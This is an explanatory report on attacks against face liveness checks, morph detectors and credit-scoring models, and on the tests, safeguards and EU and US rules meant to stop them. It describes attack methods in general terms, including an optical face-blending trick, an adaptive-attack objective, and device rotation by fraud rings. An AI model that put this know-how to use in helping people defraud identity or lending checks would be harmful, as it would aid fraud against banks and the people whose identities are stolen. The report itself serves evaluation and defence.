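Controlled tests are the best evidence on whether a defence works, because researchers who make their own attacks know how many they made and how many succeeded. Nobody can count the fake faces that got past a bank unnoticed. The tests must also measure how many honest people the defence turns away, since a liveness check could stop every attack by rejecting everybody.

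### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In October 2026, Ping An Digital Bank in Hong Kong announced that its software for spotting deepfakes had reached "a detection accuracy of over 96%", according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). The bank had tested the software in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's sandbox, where banks can try out generative AI under the guidance of the Authority, the city's banking regulator.

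The figure is hard to interpret because the bank's announcement doesn't give the mix of real and fake pictures, how many fakes the detector missed, or how many honest customers it rejected. Suppose the bank used 1,000 test pictures, half of them fake. A detector that is 96% accurate would make 40 mistakes. It might miss 40 of the 500 fakes (8%) and reject no honest customers, or catch every fake and reject 40 of the 500 honest customers. If only ten of the pictures were fake, software that accepted everything would be 99% accurate. HSBC tested a deepfake detector in the same sandbox, but Now Finance's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例* reports no figures.

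ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, separates the two errors:

- Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks accepted as live / all attacks of that type
- Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine users rejected as attacks / all genuine users

Measuring error separately for each type of attack matters because an overall rate can hide a weakness. If a check stops all of 900 paper photos but misses 50 of 100 masks, its overall error rate is only 5%, yet an attacker who knows this will use a mask and succeed half the time. The standard also defines a measure for complete systems, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of attacks that get past both the liveness check and the matcher.

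A stricter check misses fewer attacks but rejects more genuine users, so a fair comparison holds one of these error rates fixed. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, NIST measures how many attacks a check misses when it rejects 1% of genuine users, and how many genuine users it rejects when it misses 1% of attacks.

### How far apart are the products?

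NIST published its first results of this kind in Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, which covered 82 passive algorithms and nine types of attack. One algorithm, from the company ID R&D, missed almost no printed photos or screens, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Silicone masks were much harder to detect. Only three algorithms could detect them while rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which treats a higher rejection rate as unworkable in practice.

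Error rates varied even more in an earlier test by the US Department of Homeland Security. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack, and the median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one product got 88% of them wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Error rates also varied significantly between phone models.

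The Department's newer test, whose results were published in 2026, covered six active and 12 passive products. Three of the six active products kept missed attacks within the test's limit, but only one of the 12 passive ones did, according to Biometric Update. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because the active products worked with live users and the passive ones processed samples the testers had collected beforehand.

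The table shows the three products with the best published results, and what their error rates would mean for a bank with 10,000 applicants, 100 of them attackers.

| Product | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Attackers let in | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | About 2 | Under 50 |
| IDEMIA Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | About 3 | About 475 |
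| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% | 0 | About 594 |

Identy.io's product had the best security result of all 18 products (Biometric Update, *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*), but it exceeded the 5% limit on rejecting genuine users. Compared with Paravision's product, it would turn away more than 300 additional honest applicants for each additional attacker it stopped. Many of those applicants would get through on a second try, so a bank might still find the extra security worthwhile.

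Paravision says the next-best passive product had an error rate eight times as high as its own, which would be about 14%, so its result doesn't show that passive checks in general have become reliable. A bank that buys a passive liveness check without asking for both error rates could easily get a poor one. The same programme tested seven products that check identity documents, and none was robust, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

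Combining several liveness algorithms improved performance in the NIST test. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if each also rejects 2% of genuine users, the pair rejects nearly 4%. In practice, the mistakes probably overlap, because developers often train their software on the same public pictures.

### What does a certificate cover?

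Vendors often advertise that a laboratory has tested their liveness check "to ISO/IEC 30107-3". The standard sets out how to run the test and report the results, but it doesn't set a pass mark, so the laboratory or certification scheme chooses one. A certificate applies to the software version, devices and types of attack that the laboratory tested. It is weak evidence of how well a later version would perform, or of whether the product would detect a new kind of mask.

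Even if a check blocks every attack in a test, some attacks may still succeed in use, because the test covers a limited number of attempts. If a laboratory makes 150 attacks of one type and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 2%, since a check with that weakness would pass such a test about one time in 20. At that rate, a fraud ring that makes 1,000 attempts would open about 20 accounts.

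Tests with photos and masks don't measure resistance to injection, so a buyer also needs results under CEN/TS 18099, a separate European specification published in 2024. It requires laboratories to test two parts of an injection attack together: the route by which the false images enter, such as a virtual camera, and the images themselves, such as a face swap. A product might block every virtual camera the laboratory tries and still accept a good face swap that arrives by another route.

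Injection tests also go out of date sooner than tests with silicone masks, because face-swap software and ways of tampering with phones change within months. A mask from 2024 is much like one from 2026.

### Detecting morphs

Morph detectors make the same two kinds of error, but the rates have different names. The morph attack classification error rate is the share of morphs that the detector misses, and the bona fide sample classification error rate is the share of genuine photos it wrongly flags. A detector may examine the submitted photo alone or compare it with a second photo that the authority trusts, such as one taken live at the gate.

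NIST reported in 2026 that one of the best detectors caught 72% of morphs and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. If ten of 10,000 passport applications contained morphs, that detector would catch about seven of them and flag about 100 honest applicants, so only about one flag in 15 would be correct. A passport office could perhaps examine all 107 flagged photos more closely, but about three wanted people would still get passports.

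The choice of detector can make an even bigger difference than in these figures. A small comparison at the University of Notre Dame tested four detectors, trained on the same data, on 100 ordinary digital morphs, at a setting meant to flag 3% of genuine photos. Two detectors missed none of the morphs, one missed 40% and one missed all of them.

### One optical trick against three defences

That comparison served as a baseline for Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, who wanted to know whether a single trick could mislead matchers, liveness checks and morph detectors. They used an illusion from the Victorian theatre known as Pepper's ghost, in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage. In their version, the glass lays the reflection of a second face over the first, and the camera records a mixture:

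captured picture = (1 − R) × first face + R × second face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects. The resulting image resembles a morph, but the blending happens in front of the lens, so the image file contains none of the traces that blending software leaves. The attacker needs no access to the model.

The researchers recorded 100 pairs of faces and tested five open-source matchers. They set the match thresholds to give false match rates of 5% and 1%.

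| Matcher | Accepted as someone else, at 5% | Accepted as the reflected person, at 5% | Accepted as the reflected person, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.7% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| MagFace | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure is ArcFace's 32.8% of video frames, but most of those matches were with a third person who was in neither picture. That isn't surprising, because at a false match rate of 5%, a stranger's face compared with 98 others would match at least one of them 99% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Fitzsimmons and Czajka don't report how often an unaltered face matched a third person, so it is unclear whether the reflection caused these matches. The reflected person, whom an impostor would want to match, was never matched in more than 9.3% of frames.

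Both thresholds are also very loose. NIST compares one-to-one algorithms at a false match rate of one in a million, and the 1% setting allows 10,000 times as many false matches. The attack succeeded less often against every matcher at 1% than at 5%, and its success rate would presumably fall much further at a realistic setting.

The trick was more useful for evasion. At the looser threshold, four of the five matchers recognised the first person every time without the reflection, but in only 56% to 62% of frames with reflections of varying strength. A wanted person holding a sheet of glass in front of their face would attract attention at an airport, and the researchers have unattended kiosks in mind.

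The liveness results need the most caution. At the strongest setting, the three liveness models accepted between 80% and 95% of frames as live, but no living person took part. For convenience and repeatability, Fitzsimmons and Czajka showed the first face on a laptop screen and treated it as the genuine user. A face on a screen is one of the most common presentation attacks, yet the models accepted 90% to 95% of these faces even without a reflection. Adding the reflection slightly lowered the acceptance rate for two of the models and left the third about the same.

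The researchers believe that using living volunteers would not have changed their conclusions. That seems too confident for the liveness checks, which are meant to detect the differences between skin and a screen. The best products in the NIST and Homeland Security tests would probably have rejected the laptop.

The morph detectors provide better evidence because the experiment included ordinary morphs for comparison.

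| Network used in the detector | Ordinary morphs missed | Reflected mixtures missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40% | 16% |
| ConvNeXT | 0% | 20% |
| EfficientNet | 0% | 51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 61% |

ConvNeXT and EfficientNet caught every ordinary morph, but ConvNeXT missed a fifth of the optical ones and EfficientNet missed half. The weakness is that a detector can learn the traces of particular morphing software instead of what a mixture of two faces looks like. The other two detectors were so poor to begin with that their results mean little.

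The paper describes the attack as defeating all three components "simultaneously", but it reports separate tests of each one and gives no rate for getting past all three at once. For impersonation, that rate can be at most 9.3%, the lowest of the three individual rates. The study does show that separate checks can share a weakness, in which case multiplying their error rates underestimates the chance that they all fail together.

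### A credit model that did better under attack

For credit models, the most studied defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It restored FraudBench's scores on Lending Club loans, and retraining BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model blocked a repeat of the search that had fooled it. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (University of Twente, September 2026) examines whether training against one attack protects a model from others.

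The researchers used about 396,000 Lending Club loans, roughly a fifth of which had defaulted, to test three types of model: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer adapted to tables. They tried four attacks, which could change income, debt ratio, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit (mostly credit cards). Two of them, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent from the first section, were used to make a loan look safer. The third, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum, and can also swap the loan's purpose or the applicant's postcode. This noise is closer to corrupted data than to fraud because its changes are random. For the defence, the researchers trained each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered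 records.

Ranking quality is measured here by AUC, the chance that the model rates a random repaid loan as safer than a random defaulted one. With ordinary training, the three models scored 0.904, 0.901 and 0.905 on unaltered loans. The table gives their AUC under each attack, first with ordinary training and then after training on the same attack.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
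|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.862 → 0.947 | 0.873 → 0.952 | 0.868 → 0.980 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.862 → 0.948 | 0.872 → 0.959 | 0.868 → 0.976 |
| DeepFool | 0.870 → 0.904 | 0.878 → 0.901 | 0.856 → 0.907 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.861 → 0.863 | 0.855 → 0.873 | 0.864 → 0.879 |

Training on one gradient method also protected against the other, which works in much the same way, but not against random noise. A transformer trained on the fast gradient method scored 0.858 on noisy records, slightly worse than the 0.864 scored by an undefended transformer. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the transformer the most even results, with 0.979 on both gradient methods, 0.917 on DeepFool and 0.875 on noise. Its score on unaltered loans hardly changed.

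The transformer's 0.980 is the strangest figure, because the same model scored only 0.901 on unaltered loans (the 0.905 is for the version with ordinary training). It was apparently better at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones after an attacker had falsified the records, even though falsifying a record can't add genuine information about who will repay.

This is probably because the gradient attacks altered only the defaulters' records. The paper describes them as pushing defaulted loans towards the "fully paid" class, and the detailed results fit this. The ordinary transformer correctly classified 84.0% of the repaid loans, and that share stayed the same under all three targeted attacks, falling to 80.8% only under salt-and-pepper noise. Under the fast gradient method, the model predicted 1,270 more repayments than before, and the drop in the share of defaulters it caught accounts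 for almost all of the increase.

If the attack changes only defaulters' records, a model can learn to identify defaulters by the change itself. For example, if everybody states their income in whole thousands and the attack adds 300 to each defaulter's figure, a model trained on this data learns that incomes ending in 300 belong to people who don't repay. It would score very well in the test, but fail as soon as honest borrowers rounded their incomes differently or dishonest ones added 1,000.

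The alterations may have been far more conspicuous than that. The researchers rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and let the gradient attacks shift it by up to 0.1. Incomes in the original data ran up to 8.7 million dollars. They removed some implausible values before rescaling, but even if the highest remaining income was one million dollars, a shift of 0.1 would have added 100,000 dollars to an applicant's income, when the median was 64,000.

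The paper itself gives part of this explanation, attributing the high scores to a fixed-size shift that the model learns to recognise. It calls the smaller gains against DeepFool "genuine boundary hardening". The distinction is sensible because DeepFool changes each record by a different and usually smaller amount. After training on DeepFool examples, the transformer caught 70.7% of defaulters under that attack, up from 50.5%. This is the study's most believable evidence that the defence helped, but DeepFool also seems to have left the repaid loans unchanged, so even this gain may be partly artificial.

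Repeating the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US lending site, gave the same pattern for the neural network. Its AUC was 0.703 on unaltered loans and 0.822 on attacked ones after training on projected gradient descent. This confirms that the effect comes from the design of the test and not from one set of loans. All three models scored only about 0.70 on unaltered Prosper loans, so the AUC of 0.90 on Lending Club loans suggests that some feature in the Lending Club file reveals the outcome more directly than a real application would.

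A better test would also alter the repaid loans in the same way. Honest people round up their incomes too, and a defence is only useful if it can distinguish them from dishonest applicants.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The lending study also fails a basic sanity check, because its attack leaves the attacker worse off than doing nothing. After training on the fast gradient method, the transformer caught 68.4% of defaulters with unaltered records and 94.4% of those with altered ones. A fraudster who knew this would submit a truthful application, so the model would catch at most 68.4% of informed attackers. The 94.4% applies only to attackers who keep using a method the lender can already detect.

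Security researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. If a detector gives each input a suspicion score, for example, the attacker adds that score to the quantity being minimised:

minimise over δ: risk(x + δ) + w × suspicion(x + δ)

The weight w sets how much the attacker prioritises avoiding detection. The attacker then searches for inputs that fool both the model and the detector, just as the attack on the overdraft model searched for records that obeyed the domain constraints.

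In a classic 2016 demonstration, Carlini and Wagner broke a defence called defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another network. The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, largely by making the gradient too small for those attacks to follow. Carlini and Wagner changed the function that their attack minimised, and succeeded every time. The networks sorted small images, and nobody uses that defence for identity checks today, but any defence tested only against old attacks may still fail against new ones.

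Much of the evidence in the earlier sections has this gap, including the tests of the retrained overdraft model and the Brno liveness check. These tests show that a defence stops known attacks, which is useful because most offenders reuse whatever worked before, but not how it performs once a fraud ring has had a month to experiment.

A lender or bank can run an adaptive test by giving testers full access to its defence and asking them to break it, without publishing the defence. If the defence survives, it should also survive attacks by outsiders who know less about it.

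### Explanations, purification and proof

Explanation-based detection examines the reasons for a model's decision. A method called SHAP assigns each feature a positive or negative share of the model's output. The detector learns the normal pattern of these shares and flags applications that depart from it, such as an approval that rests almost entirely on stated income. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* cites a defence of this kind for peer-to-peer lending, by Straus and colleagues (2025). The method suits lenders because many already calculate these shares to explain refusals. However, it will also flag honest people with unusual finances, and an adaptive attacker can search for inputs that also produce a normal pattern of shares.

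Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the model. For a photo, this may mean blurring or compressing it, or having an image generator add noise and redraw the face. A faint pixel pattern rarely survives this, but details that distinguish one person from another can also be lost. Purification offers little protection against a face swap or a morph, because the face itself is false and there is no faint pattern to remove. In a credit application, rounding incomes to the nearest 5,000 would erase an exaggeration of 200, but an applicant can exaggerate by 10,000 instead.

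Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. This holds against every attacker, including one who knows the defence. In the most common method for images, randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the majority decision. If at least a share p of the copies agree and the noise has strength σ (sigma), the decision is safe against any change smaller than

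radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, that is less than half of one brightness step per value. A forehead patch or a pair of patterned glasses changes the picture far more, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

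Certification may be more useful to lenders, because they can state the limit in money. In the earlier example, the applicant earns 40,000 and needs to claim about 46,250 to get the loan, so the refusal is safe against any overstatement of income below roughly 6,250, as long as the other figures are correct. With a simple formula, the lender can easily calculate this margin for every refusal and ask for a payslip when it is small enough to tempt someone to overstate their income.

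## What procedures and rules limit the harm when a model is fooled?

A lender that asks for a payslip before paying out a loan gives a dishonest applicant a second thing to fake, though its credit model remains as easy to fool. Passport offices, border agencies and banks have similar procedures around their face checks. Each procedure stops some attacks and misses others, and most take up honest people's time or money or reduce their privacy. The law requires some of these procedures and leaves the rest to the institution.

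### Safeguards around a face check

The chip in a modern passport stores the holder's photo and a digital signature from the issuing country. Software that reads the chip can detect an altered photo because the signature no longer matches. A bank can run this check remotely by asking the customer to hold the passport against their phone. The check would stop forged passport images and pasted photos like those on the Hong Kong identity cards. It does not stop a morph, because the passport office signed the morphed photo, or a face swap by someone who holds the victim's genuine passport. People without a chipped document or a suitable phone need another way to prove their identity. EU countries must put chips in their passports, but banks can usually choose whether to read them.

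Taking the photo live at the passport office prevents the applicant from submitting a morph. Since May 2025 Germany has accepted only digital photos that the office takes itself or that a photographer sends over a secure connection. Honest applicants pay a small fee and lose some convenience. But a passport can be valid for ten years, so passports issued with morphs before such a change remain usable long afterwards. A fingerprint check at the border would catch some of those, and should have caught the two Slovenian passports whose chips held the real owner's prints.

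The World Economic Forum recommends that banks counter injection attacks by accepting video only from a device's own camera and logging or blocking sessions that use a virtual one. This does not stop a mask held up to a genuine camera, and it inconveniences customers with modified phones or unusual webcams. In the same paper, the Forum suggests applying these controls first to account opening, account recovery and large transactions, where a false acceptance does the most damage.

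A second proof of identity helps when the attacker has only the victim's face. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4, published in 2025) allow login by face or fingerprint only together with something the user has, such as a registered phone. A registered phone offers less protection when an account is being opened, because an impostor can register their own. A letter or message to an address that an independent source links to the real person is more useful at that stage, because it can alert the victim.

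The NIST guidelines also allow only five failed biometric logins in a row, or ten if the system has a tested liveness check, before the system must impose delays or switch to another method. An attacker with a 1% chance per try would succeed about 5% of the time in five tries, compared with 26% in 30. The limit applies to each account, however, so a fraud ring with 1,000 stolen identities gets five tries on each. Honest users seldom fail five times in a row by chance, but those the system recognises poorly may do so regularly.

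### Safeguards around a credit model

| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost to honest borrowers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income data straight from an employer, tax office or bank | Misstated incomes and forged payslips | Genuine income in a stolen name | Less privacy, and trouble for the self-employed | EU consumer credit law and US mortgage rules require some verification |
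| Low first limit | Large losses on new customers | Fraudsters who repay small loans first | Smaller loans | Mostly the lender's choice |
| Search for shared devices, addresses and phone numbers | One ring applying in many names | Rings that keep changing devices | Suspicion of families and flatmates | US identity-theft rules list shared addresses and phone numbers as warning signs |
| Monitoring after approval | Money laundering, and some defaults before the full limit is gone | A borrower who withdraws everything at once | Frozen accounts | Anti-money-laundering law |

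Getting income data from an independent source is the most direct defense against the attacks on credit models, but the rules on when lenders must do so vary. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires lenders to verify income information, using independent documents where necessary. US lenders must verify income for most mortgages using reasonably reliable third-party records, but US credit card issuers may generally rely on the income an applicant states.

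A low limit on the first loan reduces what a fraudster can gain, even if the model is no better at detecting fraud. In the earlier break-even example, a fraudster with a 10% success rate gained an average of 400 per attempt on loans of 5,000. If the first loan is only 500, the same fraudster loses an average of 50 per attempt. Synthetic identities are the exception, because the fraudsters who use them expect to start with small loans.

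Checking whether applications come from the same device would hinder anyone who opened dozens of accounts from one phone. However, the World Economic Forum reports that organised attackers rotate simulated devices and internet connections so that their applications do not look related.

### Do two checks make an attack ten times harder?

If two checks each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if half of the attacks that pass the first check also pass the second, 5% get through, the same share as with a single check that stops 95% of attacks.

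Who goes through the checks, and in what order, matters at least as much. Many institutions send only suspicious cases to the second check and let it overrule the first. The table assumes that each check also wrongly rejects 5% of honest people.

| Arrangement | Attacks that get through | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone must pass both, independent failures | 1% | 9.75% |
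| Everyone must pass both, half of the failures shared | 5% | 7.5% |
| Second check sees only people the first one flagged, independent failures | 19% | 0.25% |

In the last row, the 10% of attacks that the first check missed never reach the second, and the second wrongly clears a tenth of the 90% that the first caught. In total, 19% of attacks get through, nearly twice as many as with one check, although far fewer honest people are wrongly rejected.

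Human review of face recognition alerts can catch false matches but not missed ones. An officer who examines each alert can save an innocent passer-by from arrest, but if a wanted man's disguise keeps his score below the match threshold, there is no alert to examine.

### How good are people at matching faces?

Matching strangers' faces is surprisingly hard, even for people who do it for a living. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photos. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Years of experience made no measurable difference, although some officers were much better than others.

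Finding a face in a list of candidates is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues showed people a face and the eight most similar candidates from a passport database. Untrained students were wrong more than half the time, and passport staff who did this work daily did no better. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

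Training people to compare faces, or at least selecting those who are good at it, can help. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of several groups on 20 deliberately difficult face pairs. Forensic examiners had a median AUC of 0.93 and students 0.68 (0.5 is guessing), while the best algorithm reached 0.96. But the participants had three months to finish, which is impossible at a border desk. Algorithms have also improved a great deal since then, and there is no reason to think that examiners have.

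One result from that study supports keeping people involved. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave a median score of 1.0, higher than the score from averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiner and the software evidently made different mistakes, which is when layered checks work well.

That advantage shrinks if the reviewer sees the software's answer first. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled pairs of faces "same" or "different" as if a computer had judged them, and people made more errors when the label was wrong. It would be better for the officer to record a judgement before seeing the score, at least for a sample of cases. This would take longer and be hard to keep up at a busy airport.

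People also have trouble spotting morphs. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested several hundred observers, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries. The observers missed a considerable share of the morphs and were less accurate than the four detection algorithms in the same study. Real officers very rarely meet impostors, and laboratory studies have found that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare.

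An officer can notice things that a matcher ignores, such as a sheet of glass in front of a face. A human reviewer also exposed the Amsterdam fraud, but that reviewer was comparing a man with a woman's identity document. Human review seems to work well against obvious errors but poorly against a careful lookalike.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires "high-risk" systems to resist adversarial inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers must also declare their systems'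 accuracy in the instructions for use.

Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, identifying people for border control and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but it has important exceptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and *Migration, asylum and border control management* give examples of uses that count as high-risk and uses that don't.

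| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras searching a crowd for faces on a list | Yes |
| Border gate comparing a traveller with the passport chip | Not as remote identification |
| The same gate when it also searches a criminal database | Yes |
| Terrorist watchlist check at a fenced event, where visitors knowingly face the scanner | Not as remote identification |
| Face check for logging in to a bank account | No |
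| Morph detector that verifies travel documents at the border | No |
| Morph detector that helps decide on a visa application | Yes |
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Software that mainly detects forged identity cards or income statements | No |

The watchlist at the fenced event is the oddest entry. A terrorist who evades that scanner could do more harm than one who passes a camera in an ordinary street, yet the Commission doesn't count the scanner as "remote" because visitors take an active part in the check.

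The list makes more sense as protection for the people the systems judge. *Recital 58* of the Act justifies the credit rules by the risk that people will face discrimination or lose access to essential services. A bank's selfie check seems less likely to harm someone's rights than a camera that scans thousands of passers-by. As a result, however, the Article 15 duty does not cover the remote face checks that criminals have beaten.

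The exception covers a lender's system only if its main purpose is fraud detection. According to the law firm William Fry, a credit model that also spots fraud stays high-risk unless the fraud function is really a separate system. Some lending falls outside the list because the draft guidelines don't count holiday loans or premium credit cards as essential services. The guidelines also leave out software that only monitors borrowers after approval.

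It is also unclear how far Article 15 applies when an applicant lies. Loan applicants are allowed to fill in the form, so a provider might argue that they aren't an "unauthorised third party". And if the model correctly processes a false income, the mistake is arguably in the data. But the article's wording on inputs designed to cause mistakes suggests that it does apply. In any case, a lender that wants true incomes will get more help from credit law than from the AI Act.

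None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties for systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The Commission's guidelines are still drafts, with a final version due by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026).

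The ban on certain practices, which already applies, prohibits police from using live remote identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as preventing a genuine terrorist threat or finding suspects in serious crimes.

The Act's rules on human oversight will take effect at the same time as its other duties for high-risk systems. For remote identification, two competent people will normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border agencies. This check protects innocent people from false matches. Bauer and colleagues describe how the Consumer Credit Directive similarly protects loan applicants by giving them the right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. A refused borrower may well use that right, but a fraudster whose loan the model approved will not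 request a review.

### What US rules and anti-money-laundering guidance require

The US has no equivalent of Article 15. Its most specific rules on face checks are NIST's identity guidelines, which require controls against injection and forged media in remote identity checks. They also set a maximum false match rate of one in 10,000 for comparing a person with a document photo. At the highest of their three assurance levels, the applicant must appear in person. The guidelines are meant for federal agencies and don't bind banks, but suppliers that want government customers have a reason to build products that comply.

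In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that was long the standard reference for credit models. They told banks to have independent experts challenge each model, to compare its predictions with later outcomes, and to test how its output responds to small changes in the inputs. An unexpectedly large response could mean that the model was unstable. This test resembles one with adversarial inputs, but the guidance addressed errors and misuse and did not describe an attacker. A bank could satisfy it by changing one figure at a time, which would miss the combinations that a constrained attack finds.

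US credit law mostly regulates how lenders treat applicants. Besides the mortgage rule on income, it requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, which can give an attacker limited help, and to run a programme for detecting identity theft. It does not require them to test their models against manipulated applications.

Anti-money-laundering guidance deals with deepfakes more directly. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, published an alert about criminals who use them to get past banks' identity checks. Its warning signs include a customer who uses a webcam plug-in during a live check, a photo that also appears in an online gallery of AI-generated faces, and a device location that does not match the identity documents. The alert asks banks to include a specific key term in reports of suspected cases, which could eventually produce better statistics than newspaper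 stories. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding, in use since October 2023, require a liveness check when no employee takes part.

Criminals can read such lists too, and a plug-in is easy to avoid once everybody knows that banks look for it. Still, an ordinary fraud team can act on a list of signs right away, which it can't do with a phrase like "appropriate resilience".

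### Are the duties specific enough to change practice?

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions and a gap between its legal terms and those of machine learning research. The Act doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or say how strong a test attack should be. The strength of the attack can decide the test's result, as FraudBench showed for credit models. Under Article 15, a provider could present a weak test as evidence of resilience, and an inspector would need some expertise to object.

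European standards are supposed to fill the gap. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. But according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

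There is still a reasonable case for open wording, because attacks change and a law that prescribed today's tests would soon be out of date. The law firm Lewis Silkin points to proportionality in Article 15, which requires measures to suit the risks and circumstances. A small lender that verifies every income may not need the same defences as one that approves loans in seconds from figures applicants supply.

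Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly bought time. This is compatible with the complaint about vagueness, because a provider can face a great deal of paperwork and still not know which attacks its model has to withstand.

Precise rules don't guarantee good security either. Vietnam's rule specifies when banks must scan a customer's face for larger transfers, but gangs got past the scans with rented faces and stored portraits. The rule evidently did not ensure that the scans could tell a portrait from a person. NIST's limits on false matches and failed attempts come closer to what a buyer needs, because a laboratory can measure whether a product meets them.

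If supervisors want Article 15 to have a similar effect, they could ask each provider to report how often an independent attacker who knows the defence succeeds, and what share of honest people the defence rejects. Until they do, Article 15 will probably change providers' documentation more than their systems.
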